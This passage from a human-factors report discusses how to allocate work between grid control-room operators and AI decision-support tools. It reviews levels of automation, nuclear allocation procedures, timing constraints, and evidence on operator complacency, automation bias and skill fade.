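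The second claim is the most useful to designers and has the weakest support. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning replied to Kaber, drawing on long experience with nuclear control room simulators. They found that only four of the 18 experiments Onnasch and colleagues had pooled in 2014 used anyone other than students. They added their own experiment with licensed nuclear operators to those four. For each experiment, they reported the correlation (from -1 to 1) between the degree of automation and performance, workload or awareness.

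Of the 15 results in their table, 12 are zero. In the other three, as automation increased, routine performance fell in one and rose in another, and nuclear operators' awareness rose in the third. On this evidence, a designer who knew only the degree of automation could not have predicted how well professionals would perform. The zeros do not prove that automation had no effect, because the method counts only statistically significant differences and a small experiment can easily miss a real effect.

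Companies that tried to use levels of automation also had trouble. Jamieson and Skraaning quote a report for the US aviation regulator on airlines that wrote rigid levels into their policies and later dropped them. Pilots switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features in many combinations, which can't be ranked in a single order from least to most automated. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody said yes.

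The scales also omit questions that matter in a room with several operators. Jamieson and Skraaning ask whether a crew should deal with many separate automated tools or with one that relays information for them all, and whether one person should handle that exchange or everyone should hear it. For instance, if GridOptions proposes a plan that also affects reserves, the balancing engineer needs to know before the switching engineer acts, but the tool's level on a scale doesn't show whether that happens.

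Kaber and Endsley are right that someone has to decide who opens the breaker, and advice to make the AI a good team member does not settle that question. The four stages remain a clear way to record the decision and to compare two tools. They can also describe a division that changes with the time available, if the designer writes down each version. The levels are much less useful for predicting how operators will perform. Dekker and Woods's objection is strongest against designers who stop once they have filled in the table, because the table has no row for new work such as checking and coordination.

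### The tasks that automation leaves behind

In the 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge asked what happens when designers automate everything they can. Power grids were an opening example in the paper, as Marot and colleagues point out. Bainbridge argued that people are left with whatever tasks designers could not work out how to automate. Nobody chose these tasks because they suited people or belonged together. They tend to be rare and hard, and the machine now handles the easier cases that once gave operators practice.

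Bainbridge also saw a difficulty in having operators monitor the automation. A company installs software because it can weigh more information or decide faster than a person can, so the operator cannot check each decision as it is made and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Fitts's 1951 report similarly advised against relying on people to watch automatic equipment, although it acknowledged that people did so at electrical substations. It suggested that machines should monitor people instead, as an interlock does in a control room when it blocks a dangerous switching command.

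RTE's plans for an AI assistant show how a sensible comparison can lead to Bainbridge's problem. In 2020 Marot and colleagues distinguished fast, intuitive thinking from slow, deliberate reasoning. They proposed that AI should strengthen the operator's intuition, while the operator stayed in charge by reasoning deliberately. At the time, AI recognised patterns well but could not reason about causes. It has since become much better at reasoning, so the same comparison might now justify giving it more of the work.

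Dividing the work this way could interfere with how operators become experts. The RTE team says that new operators have to reason slowly through situations that experts recognise at once, and that they learn to recognise them through training and feedback. If an assistant supplies the answer each time, newcomers may never develop their own intuition to check it against. Marot and colleagues warned that persuasive recommendations could gradually erode operators' deep knowledge of their area, with potentially catastrophic results when the system fails. They called for regular training and manual problem-solving.

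Even if Bainbridge's argument is right, automation may still make the grid safer overall. Suppose a control room handles 100 cases of congestion a month, 95 routine and 5 difficult. Working by hand, operators mishandle one routine case and one difficult one. A tool then takes over the routine cases and gets them all right. If the operators still mishandle one difficult case, the number of errors has halved. If lack of practice makes them mishandle two, the total is unchanged, but both errors are now in difficult cases, which are more likely to end in a loss of supply. The outcome therefore depends on how quickly skill fades and how much harm each kind of error does, and both need to be measured in experiments.

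The argument does give designers a reason to consider what work operators will have left before automating the next task. A routine case may be worth leaving to operators because it prepares them for a difficult one, even if software would handle it slightly better and designers comparing only abilities would automate it.

### Should the remaining tasks form a meaningful role?

Mussi and colleagues, writing for the European research project AI4REALNET, keep much of Fitts's approach but add a condition based on this concern. AI would take tasks that need speed and precision, and people would keep decisions that need judgement, ethics and an understanding of context. The condition is that the functions left to a person must form a "psychologically sensible role". People should understand why they do each task and how it connects with what their colleagues and the AI are doing. They should also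 learn how their decisions turned out.

Part of this dates to 1951, when Fitts recommended that human tasks be active and intrinsically interesting. The newer condition applies to the whole set of tasks, because tasks that are reasonable on their own can add up to a poor job. For example, an operator might approve switching proposals for unfamiliar parts of the country, correct forecast data in between, and never find out whether any of the proposals worked.

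Mussi and colleagues suggest that one way to meet the condition is to make the operator a "director" who gives instructions to AI agents, which then divide up the detailed work. To deal with congestion, the operator might ask for a plan that keeps a region secure until midnight without changing the output of any power station, and the agents would search for one. In another example from the same paper, the roles are almost reversed, and the operator receives an instruction to reduce the load in a region by 20%, with an explanation of the local actions that would achieve it. Both designs have one layer that sets goals and another that carries them out, but the operator sets the goal only in the first.

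The paper bases its claim that a director would stay engaged and aware on research into work design and job satisfaction, and it reports no experiment testing that claim. It also combines the claim that operators might find a coherent role more satisfying with the claim that they might run the grid better in it, though one could be true without the other. Satisfaction matters to the operators and to a company that has to recruit and keep them, but the safety case needs evidence on performance.

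To test the performance claim, researchers would first have to define a coherent role without reference to results. Otherwise they could decide whether a role was coherent by how well it worked, and no finding could count against the claim. They might require, for example, that an operator follow each problem from the first warning to the outcome and have a real choice of action.

Researchers could then compare two groups of operators in a simulator over several weeks. Both groups would use the same AI tool and make the same number of decisions by hand. Each operator in one group would look after a single region and follow each problem there until it was resolved. The other group would do the same tasks in a scattered order, moving between regions and rarely seeing the results. The researchers would include cases in which the tool gave bad advice, and measure how often each group noticed,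 how well they understood the state of the grid and how meaningful they found the work.

Even if the first group did better, the reason might be that those operators knew more about the recent history of their region, not that their work was more meaningful. To test this, a third group could do the scattered tasks but get a short briefing on the region before each decision. If the third group did as well as the first, the company would need a better display more than a new role. If it still did worse, and the difference was largest among operators who found the scattered work pointless, the case for a meaningful role would be much stronger. Finding enough participants would be hard. GridOptions had only eight users at TenneT when researchers evaluated it, so several TSOs would probably have to run the experiment together.

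## How can a designer work out an allocation step by step?

Designers of nuclear control rooms have a written procedure for dividing work between people and machines. They list the functions the plant needs, set the performance each one requires, assign them, check the resulting job as a whole, test it and revise. A TSO could follow the same steps but would have to pay closer attention to time, because an operator may have a day to deal with one case of congestion and only minutes for the next.

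### The nuclear procedure

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, commissioned the procedure in the early 1980s. According to *A Methodology for Allocating Nuclear Power Plant Control Functions* (Pulliam, Price and colleagues, 1983), it was meant to address designers' failure to allocate functions in an orderly way across a whole system. An earlier study of American military projects had found no case in which they did so, even though regulations required it. Designers tended to automate as much as they could afford without considering whether they should.

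NRC staff now review proposed control rooms against a later NRC guide, the *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (2012). The guide starts from the plant's goals and breaks them down into functions, then into the equipment and human actions that carry them out. The designer states six things about each high-level function. The table shows these six for the grid function of keeping the lines in one region within their limits.

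| What the designer states | Grid example |
|---|---|
| The purpose of the function | No line overloads, even after the loss of any single element |
| What shows that the plant needs it | Contingency analysis puts a line above 100% of its limit |
| What shows that it is available | The breakers for the remedy are in service and respond to remote control |
| What shows that it is operating | Breakers change position in the planned order |
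| What shows that it is working | The calculated loading after a fault falls |
| What shows that it can stop | The forecast shows that the normal layout would be secure again |

The designer then sets the performance the function demands, such as how quickly, how often and how precisely someone or something has to act. Only after this does the designer decide who does it. Pulliam and colleagues put the questions in a fixed order:

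1. Does the function have to be automatic? It does if regulations require it, if the place is too dangerous for people, or if people cannot react fast enough.
2. Does a person have to do it? Their examples are developing a strategy, detecting patterns or trends, and deciding what an event means or how much it matters.
3. If neither applies, which arrangement is best, given the cost and what is technically possible?

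The designer asks these questions about the whole system, then each subsystem, then smaller parts. "Relieve congestion" is too broad to assign, but "calculate the flows after each possible loss" clearly belongs to software. Like Fitts's list, the examples under question 2 need updating.

The NRC guide offers five arrangements, from fully manual to fully automatic. In between, people and machines can share a function, the machine can act when a person tells it to, or it can act alone except in situations defined in advance. The designer has to give a reason for each choice, such as good experience with an earlier design or the need to keep people involved enough to take over.

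Next, the designer adds up all the work left to people. The total has to include watching the automatic functions, noticing when they fail and taking over from them. Pulliam and colleagues also ask whether operators would accept the resulting job, and whether it is coherent and makes them feel supported and important. If the answer is no, the designer reassigns the functions.

At first, the designer can only test an allocation on paper, by comparing its demands with known human abilities. Once there is a mock-up or prototype, people can try it. *Addressing Function Allocation for the Digital Transformation of Existing Nuclear Power Plants* (Kovesdi, 2022) recommends simulator tests in which operators do realistic tasks while engineers, managers and the software's supplier watch. The NRC expects the plant's owner to keep the analysis up to date until the plant closes, because a later change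 can affect functions that seem unrelated to it.

The procedure sets the order of the decisions, but people still have to make them. Pulliam and colleagues wrote that "there is no cookie cutter", because designers could not measure many of the factors and had almost no data on how well people perform mental work such as diagnosis. They therefore left the decisions to a panel of engineers, human-factors specialists and experienced operators. Each round could involve several hundred decisions, so they advised the panel to decide quickly, test often and let its leader settle disagreements.

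They also wanted the panel to record the alternatives it considered and its reasons. For a TSO adopting AI, this record may be the most useful part of the procedure. If the panel left a task to operators because the software of the day was too slow, the TSO can reconsider that decision when faster software arrives, but faster software is no reason to reconsider a decision made to keep operators in practice.

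### Are newer methods better?

In their review of 123 sources, Dickerson and colleagues also asked whether newer methods had overtaken the 1983 one. Purely descriptive methods, which set out the possible arrangements in words, were used in 39% of the sources. Another 24% used quantitative methods, 27% mixed the two, and the rest fitted none of these groups. Quantitative methods were not significantly newer than descriptive ones.

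One quantitative method divides an assembly job between a worker and a robot. It first estimates how demanding each task is and assigns the tasks accordingly. It then monitors the worker's speed and errors, and gives the robot more to do if the worker falls behind. Such monitoring is practical when a computer can count finished parts, but it would be harder in a grid control room, where an operator who looks idle may be thinking through the next contingency.

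Dickerson and colleagues conclude that all three kinds of method can be effective, depending on the setting. However, they sorted the methods by type and did not compare how well control rooms designed with each one performed. They also dropped any search term that returned more than 1,000 results, which affected even central topics such as function allocation. They partly made up for this by following up reference lists, which added 44 sources, but the percentages are still only a rough guide.

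Kovesdi, of Idaho National Laboratory, finds four weaknesses in the nuclear guidance. It suits new plants better than existing ones, focuses on safety rather than production, offers little on teamwork, and has few published examples of its use. The first weakness would matter most to a TSO, which usually adds tools to a working control room. If the TSO buys a product that allows only a few settings, the supplier has already made part of the allocation, and the TSO has to find out what the supplier decided.

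### Five requirements for the result

A designer can follow every step and still end up with a poor allocation. *Requirements for Effective Function Allocation* (Feigh and Pritchett, 2014) sets out five requirements that any allocation should meet, drawn from a critical review of the literature, including studies of aviation. The list below gives each requirement with an invented grid example of a breach.

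1. **Each person or machine must be capable of each function it has.** A TSO relies on software to approve switching plans, but the software calculates only power flows. It approves a plan that leaves one town with dangerously low voltage.
2. **Each must be capable of all its functions together.** An operator can easily approve a proposal, direct a field crew or replace a failed forecast. During a storm, all three jobs arrive within five minutes.
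3. **The teamwork it creates must be reasonable.** Software manages the north of the grid and an operator manages the south. Every switching action near the boundary affects both, so the operator spends more time entering updates for the software than managing the south.
4. **It must fit the way the work unfolds over time.** A tool issues a new plan every five minutes, but each plan takes 12 minutes to carry out. The operator is halfway through one plan when the next arrives, and the new plan assumes that no switching has begun.
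5. **It must result from a deliberate decision.** A tool arrives with a factory setting that lets it act if nobody objects within two minutes. Nobody at the TSO chose the setting, and some operators do not know about it.

A designer can check the first requirement largely from specifications and test results. The second, third and fourth are harder to check this way because they depend on how events overlap. The average workload can be manageable even when the storm in the second example would overwhelm any operator. Feigh and Pritchett therefore argue that many faults in an allocation show up only in detailed simulation or real operation. They also want designers to look for these faults early, before the company pays for software that would be expensive to change.

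Their first requirement also concerns accountability. Designers often ask only whether a machine can do a job in expected conditions, though for a human colleague they would also ask whether that person could answer for the result. Since a machine cannot answer for the result, a person usually remains responsible for what it does. That person then has the extra job of checking the machine, which the designer should count under the second requirement.

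### Plotting who does what, and when

Designers need to see these overlaps before they build anything. The Joint Control Framework (Lundberg and Johansson, 2021) offers a way to do this. *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) applies the framework to congestion at TenneT.

The framework produces a chart that looks a little like a musical score, with time running from left to right. Each point shows a person or an AI perceiving, deciding or acting, or the AI presenting information or making a suggestion. The point's height shows how abstract the matter is, on a scale of six levels.

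| Level, from most to least abstract | Example from congestion management |
|---|---|
| Frames | Recognising the situation as congestion rather than a voltage problem |
| Goals | Avoiding overloads and having a backup plan |
| Values | Weighing safety against efficiency |
| Generic | Adapting a substation layout that can be reused |
| Implementation | Organising the steps of a specific plan with colleagues |
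| Physical | Seeing a breaker's position, or phoning someone to switch it |

Suppose an AI detects an overload, works out a plan and asks an operator to approve it. The AI's points would run from the physical level up to the values level. The operator would have two points, one for perceiving the options and one for deciding between them, both at the values level. The designer could see at a glance that the operator never looks at the equipment or the order of the steps. The horizontal gap between the AI's suggestion and the operator's decision is the time available for checking. A single level of automation would not show what the operator never looks at or how much time there is to check.

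### Three patterns for TenneT

Koster and colleagues used the framework to design three ways for operators and AI to deal with congestion together. They began with two sessions in TenneT's control room, in which senior and regional operators thought aloud as they worked. The operators' decisions depended heavily on how much time they had and how far they could trust the forecast. They had plenty of time a day ahead, when the forecast was uncertain, but little time to solve the problem once it was clear in real time.

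| | Real time | Intraday | Day ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast uncertainty | Low | Medium | High |
| Operator's main task | Narrow the search and choose | Set priorities and refine plans | Compare possible situations |
| AI's main task | Find a remedy fast | Recalculate within the operator's limits | Study several forecasts |
| Result | One plan | A set of plans to use in stages | Groups of plans for different forecasts |

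The real-time pattern begins when a piece of equipment fails unexpectedly. The AI detects the failure and alerts the operator, who decides that the problem needs immediate action and looks at the existing plans. Because one element is already out, the operator wants an N-2 study, which examines what would happen if another failed too. The operator tells the AI which region to study and gives it less than five minutes. The AI returns options with their advantages and disadvantages, and the operator picks one. Most of this happens at the lower levels of the chart, because nobody needs to debate the goal.

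In the intraday pattern, the operator and the AI build a plan in several rounds. The operator notices that one substation layout appears in most of the good plans, holds it fixed, and asks the AI to find a second substation to go with it. Some congestion remains, so the operator holds both substations fixed and asks again. This produces a series of actions that the operator can take one at a time as the forecast becomes clearer. The AI keeps testing the series against new forecasts and alerts the operator if it stops working well.

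The day-ahead pattern starts with four forecasts that all show congestion, but in different places and of different severity. The operator picks two that differ and asks the AI for remedies for each. The AI then tests the remedies for one forecast against the other to find a plan that would work for both. The operator can adopt this plan but wait to carry it out, since the forecast may still change.

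In all three patterns, the operator can send instructions back to the AI, which GridOptions does not allow. Koster and colleagues also sketched a screen that would combine the patterns on one timeline, from the present to 48 hours ahead. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025), the thesis behind the paper, includes expert feedback on the final design. But the patterns are still designs drawn from two sessions at one TSO, and the paper reports no test of whether they helped operators find better plans or find them sooner.

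### A worked example with eight minutes to decide

The times in this example are illustrative. At 6:00 pm a line fails and pushes a neighbouring line above its limit. The second line heats up gradually, so it can carry the extra power for 20 minutes. The switching steps that relieve the overload take 12 minutes. The latest time to decide is therefore 6:08 pm, 20 − 12 = 8 minutes after the overload begins.

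The operator gets only part of the eight minutes. Suppose the control system takes one minute to detect and confirm the overload, and the AI takes three minutes to find and test a remedy. That leaves 8 − 1 − 3 = 4 minutes. Suppose also that an operator needs six minutes to check an unfamiliar proposal properly, by reading the steps, looking for recent reports of faulty equipment and phoning the neighbouring control room. The operator is two minutes short. If a procedure required the operator to approve the remedy, the operator could meet the deadline only by skipping part of the check, even though the written procedure would look safe.

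Four other allocations would fit within the eight minutes.

| Allocation | Detection | Computing | Operator's check | Total | Time to spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check a new proposal | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 | −2 |
| Choose from a smaller set of options | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Confirm a plan made in advance | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Pre-approved action | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Automatic action | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

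The designer can limit the AI to a few remedies that operators already know from training. The AI then finishes sooner, and the operator has less to check. However, the set may not include the best remedy, and in bad conditions it may not include any that work. The operator would then have used most of the available time and would still need a remedy.

Operators can plan for this failure in advance by studying it the evening before and agreeing on a remedy. If the failure happens, the AI tests the plan against live measurements and the operator confirms that nothing important has changed. A human still makes a real decision, but the preparation takes many hours and most of the failures studied never happen. Planning in advance also doesn't help with a failure that nobody studied.

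With a *pre-approved action*, the operator authorises one specific remedy for one specific failure at the start of the shift, and the software carries it out if that failure occurs. The operator still decides, but does so before knowing the exact circumstances. If a crew starts work at the substation at 5:00 pm, for example, someone has to remember to withdraw the approval.

Under *automatic action*, the AI finds a remedy and carries it out without the operator's approval. It can deal with failures that nobody foresaw, but no person checks the remedy before switching begins. Operators also lose practice at finding remedies. The operator could use the four spare minutes to object, but an operator who needs six minutes to check the remedy would often have to decide whether to object before finishing the check.

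When operators can foresee a failure, designers should usually prefer the advance plan, because it leaves a margin and someone has properly checked the remedy.

 The other allocations are better suited to failures that nobody has studied, or to cases where even a short confirmation would take too long.

A TSO may also be able to extend the deadline for deciding. If remote-controlled switches cut the time the remedy takes from 12 minutes to 7, the deadline moves to 13 minutes, and the full ten-minute process fits with three minutes to spare. The TSO has to pay for the equipment, but the operator still makes the whole decision.

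The result depends heavily on the checking time, and a designer needs to know more than the average. If checks take six minutes on average, many will take longer, especially when the operator is on the phone as the alert arrives. Koster and colleagues limit computing time in their real-time pattern but not the operator's checking time, so a TSO would have to measure it in a simulator, on busy shifts as well as quiet ones.

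The order of the steps matters too. In the real-time pattern, the operator reads the existing plans and narrows the search before the AI starts calculating. If these steps took two minutes and the AI still needed three, the operator would have only two minutes left to check the result. Narrowing the search is worthwhile only if it saves more time in computing and checking than it takes. Alternatively, the AI could start a broad search at once while the operator decides where to focus.

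### Allocations that change with conditions

No single row of the table suits every overload, so a TSO could let the allocation depend on the time available. With the same illustrative figures, the rule might be:

- 10 minutes or more: the operator checks a new proposal
- 6 to 10 minutes: the operator chooses from a smaller set of options
- 4 to 6 minutes: the operator confirms a plan made in advance
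- 2 to 4 minutes: the software carries out a pre-approved action

Researchers call an allocation adaptable if the person switches between these arrangements and adaptive if the machine does. An adaptive system needs a trigger, such as the time left, the number of alarms, the operator's recent errors, or a bodily measure like heart rate.

Dickerson and colleagues found that 111 of their 123 sources discussed how to keep people in the loop, and report that these favoured changeable allocations over fixed ones. The claimed benefits included better awareness, more manageable workload and less loss of skill. Most of the sources recommended that the person decide when the allocation changes, partly so that the automation would not surprise people. The researchers did not report how large the benefits were, and they left out research on driving, where people and automation often hand control back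 and forth. Their review is reasonable evidence for trying changeable allocations in a grid simulator, but not enough to justify putting them straight into a control room.

Each kind of switching has a drawback. An adaptable system gives the operator one more decision to make, often when there are already too many. A busy operator may hand work over too late or forget to take it back. An adaptive system avoids these problems, but the operator has to keep track of changes the system makes.

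Both kinds can leave people unsure who is in charge. Suppose an operator has 11 minutes and begins checking a new proposal. Two minutes later, a fresh measurement shows the line heating faster than expected, and the time left drops to three minutes. An adaptive system following the rule above would start the pre-approved action. If the operator has not noticed the change and is phoning a crew to begin a different remedy, the two sets of switching could produce a layout that nobody has tested. A task can also be left undone if the software hands it back because a measurement has failed and the operator misses the message.

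Dickerson and colleagues cite an evaluation which found that the NRC's guidance adequately covered monitoring and detecting failures, but not what should trigger a switch or how the operator's role changes afterwards.

A designer can reduce the confusion by showing on screen who holds each task and by forbidding a switch while someone is partway through an action. The system could also wait for the operator to acknowledge each handover, but if that takes 30 seconds, the designer has to subtract them from the minutes available as well.

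## How does a poor division of work make operators perform worse?

An operator can acknowledge a handover in 30 seconds and still not be ready for the task. Researchers call operators "out of the loop" when they have lost track of a process that a machine is running and have become slow to take it over. In *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, Kaber and Endsley (1997) attribute this to the kind of allocation that Bainbridge criticised, in which people get whatever work the designers could not automate, much of it monitoring.

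A poor division of work can weaken an operator's awareness, attention, judgement of advice, skill and ability to handle sudden work. These effects have different causes, so a design that prevents one may not prevent the others. The main experiments tested students, pilots and doctors rather than grid operators, so most conclusions about grid control rooms are inferences.

### Losing track while the machine chooses

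An operator who searches for a remedial action by hand learns about the grid. To relieve an overloaded line, the operator looks at the neighbouring lines, finds that one is out for maintenance, and rules out a substation where the voltage is already low. None of this appears in the final switching order, but the operator learns from it what would happen if something else failed. If software does the search, the operator may know that the grid is secure without knowing why. If the software stops working, the operator has to find out which couplers are open and what they were protecting against before looking for a new remedy.

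In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied this effect by having participants do a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules to a case and gives advice. After the program failed, low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions. The researchers concluded that the most likely reason was that participants had shifted from active to passive thinking, judging the program's answers instead of working out their own. The amount of awareness participants lost depended heavily on how much control they kept.

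Automation can also hide the signs that something is wrong. Kaber and Endsley describe a Boeing 747 whose autopilot used the rudder to compensate for a gradually failing engine. The pilots did not know about the problem until the autopilot failed, and the aircraft fell thousands of feet before they recovered it. Automatic equipment on a grid can similarly hold voltage steady while its spare capacity runs out. The voltage reading looks normal until the equipment reaches its limit, so an operator who watches only that reading gets very little warning.

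Kaber and Endsley studied how much control people need to keep by having 30 students play a game in which coloured boxes drifted towards the centre of a screen. The students earned points for eliminating boxes and lost points for any that reached the centre. They could not eliminate every box, so they had to plan. The researchers compared ten arrangements, from fully manual to fully automatic, in ten-minute trials. In some trials, the automation handed control back three times without warning, for a minute each time. In others, the researchers paused the game to measure the students' situation awareness.

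Students dealt with the most boxes when the computer only helped to carry out their choices. They dealt with fewer when it also helped to devise strategies, perhaps because comparing its ideas with their own took time. They missed the most boxes when they had no automation. In the talk *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft* (2000), Endsley reports that with the same ten arrangements, people recovered most slowly from a failure when they could queue tasks well in advance. A grid operator would face a similar problem after approving twelve switching steps and turning to other work. If the sequence stopped at step seven, the operator would first have to work out what state the substation was in.

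A ten-minute game played by students is very different from a night shift, and the effect does not always appear in professionals. In the nuclear simulator experiment by Jamieson and Skraaning, operators' awareness rose with automation. Automating tedious work may give operators more time to study the whole grid, but automating the search for a remedy removes one of their main reasons to study it.

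### Watching a machine that rarely fails

Control rooms can receive far more alarms than anyone can read, so it makes sense for software to show only the important ones. But after the filter has been right for months, an operator who is busy arranging outages by phone may check the full list less often. If the filter then hides an important alarm, the operator may miss it.

Operators may miss such a failure because their attention declines after a long period of watching, which researchers call a vigilance problem, or because they check a machine too little when it seems dependable, which researchers call complacency. *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced 'Complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the first experiments to measure how complacency affects performance. Forty people completed four 30-minute sessions on a simple flight simulator. They steered and managed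 fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked for malfunctions in the aircraft's systems. The routine missed some, and the participants had to catch them. Its reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for the others.

After about 20 minutes, people whose automated routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than people whose routine varied in reliability. But when monitoring was their only task, people caught failures very efficiently, whatever the routine's reliability. This suggests that they could see the failures but missed them when they had other jobs to do at the same time and the machine's behaviour gave them no reason to look more closely. Constant low reliability had the same effect, so people can become complacent even about a machine that fails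 fairly often, if it fails at a steady rate.

Grid operators nearly always have other tasks, so this result is more relevant to them than the simple simulator might suggest. It does not rule out vigilance problems, though. A shift lasts much longer than 30 minutes, and Kaber and Endsley report that people also miss events after prolonged monitoring. An operator assigned only to watch the AI might therefore avoid complacency but become bored and miss events anyway.

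It can be hard to say how much checking is enough. Suppose a filter wrongly hides one alarm in 10,000. An operator who read every hidden alarm would have no time left to run the grid, so missing that one does not prove that the operator was careless. The company needs a standard for how often operators should check before it can call the miss complacency, and few operators could set a sensible standard themselves without knowing how often the filter fails.

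Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* and concluded that both experts and novices become complacent, and that simple practice does not overcome their complacency.

### Following wrong advice and missing what the machine does not flag

Complacency concerns how well a person monitors a machine, while automation bias concerns the decisions a person makes with its help. Automation bias can lead an operator to act on wrong advice, which is an error of commission, or to fail to act because the machine gave no warning, which is an error of omission.

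| Problem | What the machine does | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| Complacency | Runs a process that goes wrong | Checks too rarely and notices late |
| Automation bias, commission | Recommends a bad action | Takes it despite signs that it is wrong |
| Automation bias, omission | Fails to flag a real problem | Treats the lack of a warning as an all-clear |

In a commission error, an operator might follow a tool's recommendation to open a coupler even though a field crew has reported that the breaker is sticking. In an omission error, the software might list three dangerous contingencies but leave out a fourth because its model of the grid wrongly shows a line as in service. The operator then deals with only the three listed.

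The two problems overlap, and Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that attention is central to both. An operator who never opened the crew's report made much the same mistake as one who never opened the full alarm list. But an operator may also read the report and still trust the software over it. A company could tell these cases apart by recording which screens operators open before they decide. A better display might help operators who never look at the contrary evidence, while those who look and discount it probably misjudge how often the tool is right.

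Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias among novices and experts, in individuals and in teams, and concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. The finding about teams matters for control rooms, where a second person often confirms a decision. If both people start from the same recommendation, the second check may add little.

The 1987 crash of a Northwest Airlines jet at Detroit is a severe example of an omission error. The jet crashed on take-off because its crew had not set the flaps and slats that give a wing extra lift at low speed. According to Kaber and Endsley, the crew relied on an automatic warning instead of checking the settings by hand. The warning failed, and all but one of the people on board died.

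Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, created a similar situation in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. They secretly disabled the warnings for instrument failures, then gave 16 airline pilots a faulty heading indicator, a faulty altimeter and a blockage that made every airspeed reading wrong. The pilots had more frequent and serious problems recognising failures and doing other mental tasks than handling the aircraft. The experiment cannot show how much of this was due to automation bias, because the pilots may have been out of practice at comparing instruments.

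The pilots could not detect the blockage by comparing airspeed readings, because all the readings agreed. Grid operators can face the same problem. If a faulty measurement feeds both an AI's recommendation and the contingency analysis that tests it, the results will also agree, and the operator may take their agreement as confirmation. An independent check needs a different source of information, such as a phone call to the substation.

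These findings come from aids that predate language models. A language model can support a wrong recommendation with a fluent explanation, which gives the operator more to check but may also make the advice more convincing. TenneT's evaluation of GridOptions included no bad options, so it doesn't show which effect is stronger. A proper test would give some operators wrong advice and others no advice on the same cases. If 40% of the advised group and 25% of the unadvised group chose the wrong remedy, the advice would account for 15 percentage points, and the remaining 25 would reflect the difficulty of the cases.

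### Skills that fade without use

When software takes over a task, operators stop practising it, and some of their skills fade faster than others. In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly on instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. The trainees had mostly kept their ability to scan the instruments and handle the controls, but their cognitive skills, such as remembering procedures, picturing the aircraft's position and recognising abnormal situations, had deteriorated significantly.

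Casner and colleagues asked whether the same happens to people who keep flying but leave much of the work to automation. Their 16 pilots averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flight time. Only two said they at least sometimes practised with all the automatic aids off, yet most flew well by hand. On arrival at the airport, they missed 4 of 48 speed targets by more than 10 knots with the autopilot on and 7 of 48 without the automatic aids, a difference that was not statistically significant. They had more trouble when the pace increased, missing 12 of 32 speed targets in one of the hand-flying conditions during the climb after an abandoned landing.

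In the navigation test, the 16 pilots had to navigate without the flight computer, which stores the route and moves from one step to the next. None of them had been practising this. Fifteen could still tune the radio navigation equipment correctly. But on 5 of 32 altitude assignments, pilots strayed by more than 300 feet, and the average error in those five cases was 4,686 feet. An error that large seems more likely to come from forgetting a step than from unsteady handling.

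About every two minutes, the researchers also asked the pilots what they were thinking about. With the autopilot on, their thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20% of the time, compared with 11.7% when they flew by hand with guidance on the display and 6.9% when they flew by hand without it. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on also tended to do worse on the cognitive tasks. Following the computer's work may help maintain a skill, or pilots who are already weak at navigation may find the computer's work harder to follow. A sample of 16 pilots is too small to show which explanation is right. Casner and colleagues also did not test the same pilots earlier in their careers, so they inferred the decline from the pilots' training and the earlier research.

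If the pattern carries over to grids, operators are in a worse position than pilots, because their work involves very little hand-eye skill. It is easy to remember how to send a command to a breaker, but knowing which breaker to open, in what order, and how the rest of the grid will respond is the kind of skill that faded in pilots. An operator who chooses from a table of plans every evening might go months without working one out themselves.

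More direct evidence about AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI software can mark possible growths on the screen. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues studied what happened at four Polish centres when doctors who had begun using such software worked without it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the figures:

| Colonoscopies without AI | Before AI arrived | After AI arrived |
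|---|---|---|
| Number | 795 | 648 |
| Found at least one adenoma | 226 | 145 |
| Detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% |

An adenoma is a growth that can turn into cancer. The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors. All 19 doctors were experienced. Each period covered only three months, so if the AI caused the decline, it did so quickly.

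Other causes are possible because the study used existing records and did not assign doctors to work with or without AI. The patients in the later period may have been less likely to have adenomas, especially if doctors tended to use the AI for patients at higher risk. Seasonal or other changes at the centres could also have contributed. A control group of centres that had not yet adopted AI would have helped to rule out such changes. A prospective Norwegian trial, *Learning and Deskilling Effects of Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy Among Endoscopists*, addresses the same question by measuring the share of examinations that find a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

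Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have kept their skill but got used to waiting for the software to mark something, and so searched less actively without it. That habit might fade within a few shifts, whereas a lost skill needs retraining. AI could affect beginners differently. *The Implementation of Computer-Aided Detection in an Initial Endoscopy Training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees who learned with AI did better in their later colonoscopies. The study compared only six doctors, but the result makes sense if the software showed trainees growths they would otherwise have missed. An AI that tells a new operator why a line is about to overload could teach in a similar way, as long as the operator still has to make some decisions alone.

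### Too little work, then too much

Companies often buy automation to reduce workload, but it may do so at the wrong time. Routine cases are the easiest to automate and tend to fall in quiet periods, when operators already have time. In an emergency, the automation may meet conditions it cannot handle or need new instructions. Endsley's talk cites pilots' reports that their workload in critical phases of flight was the same or higher with automation. It also cites findings that switching automation on when people were already busy added to their workload, and that people rated monitoring as demanding even though it involves little visible activity.

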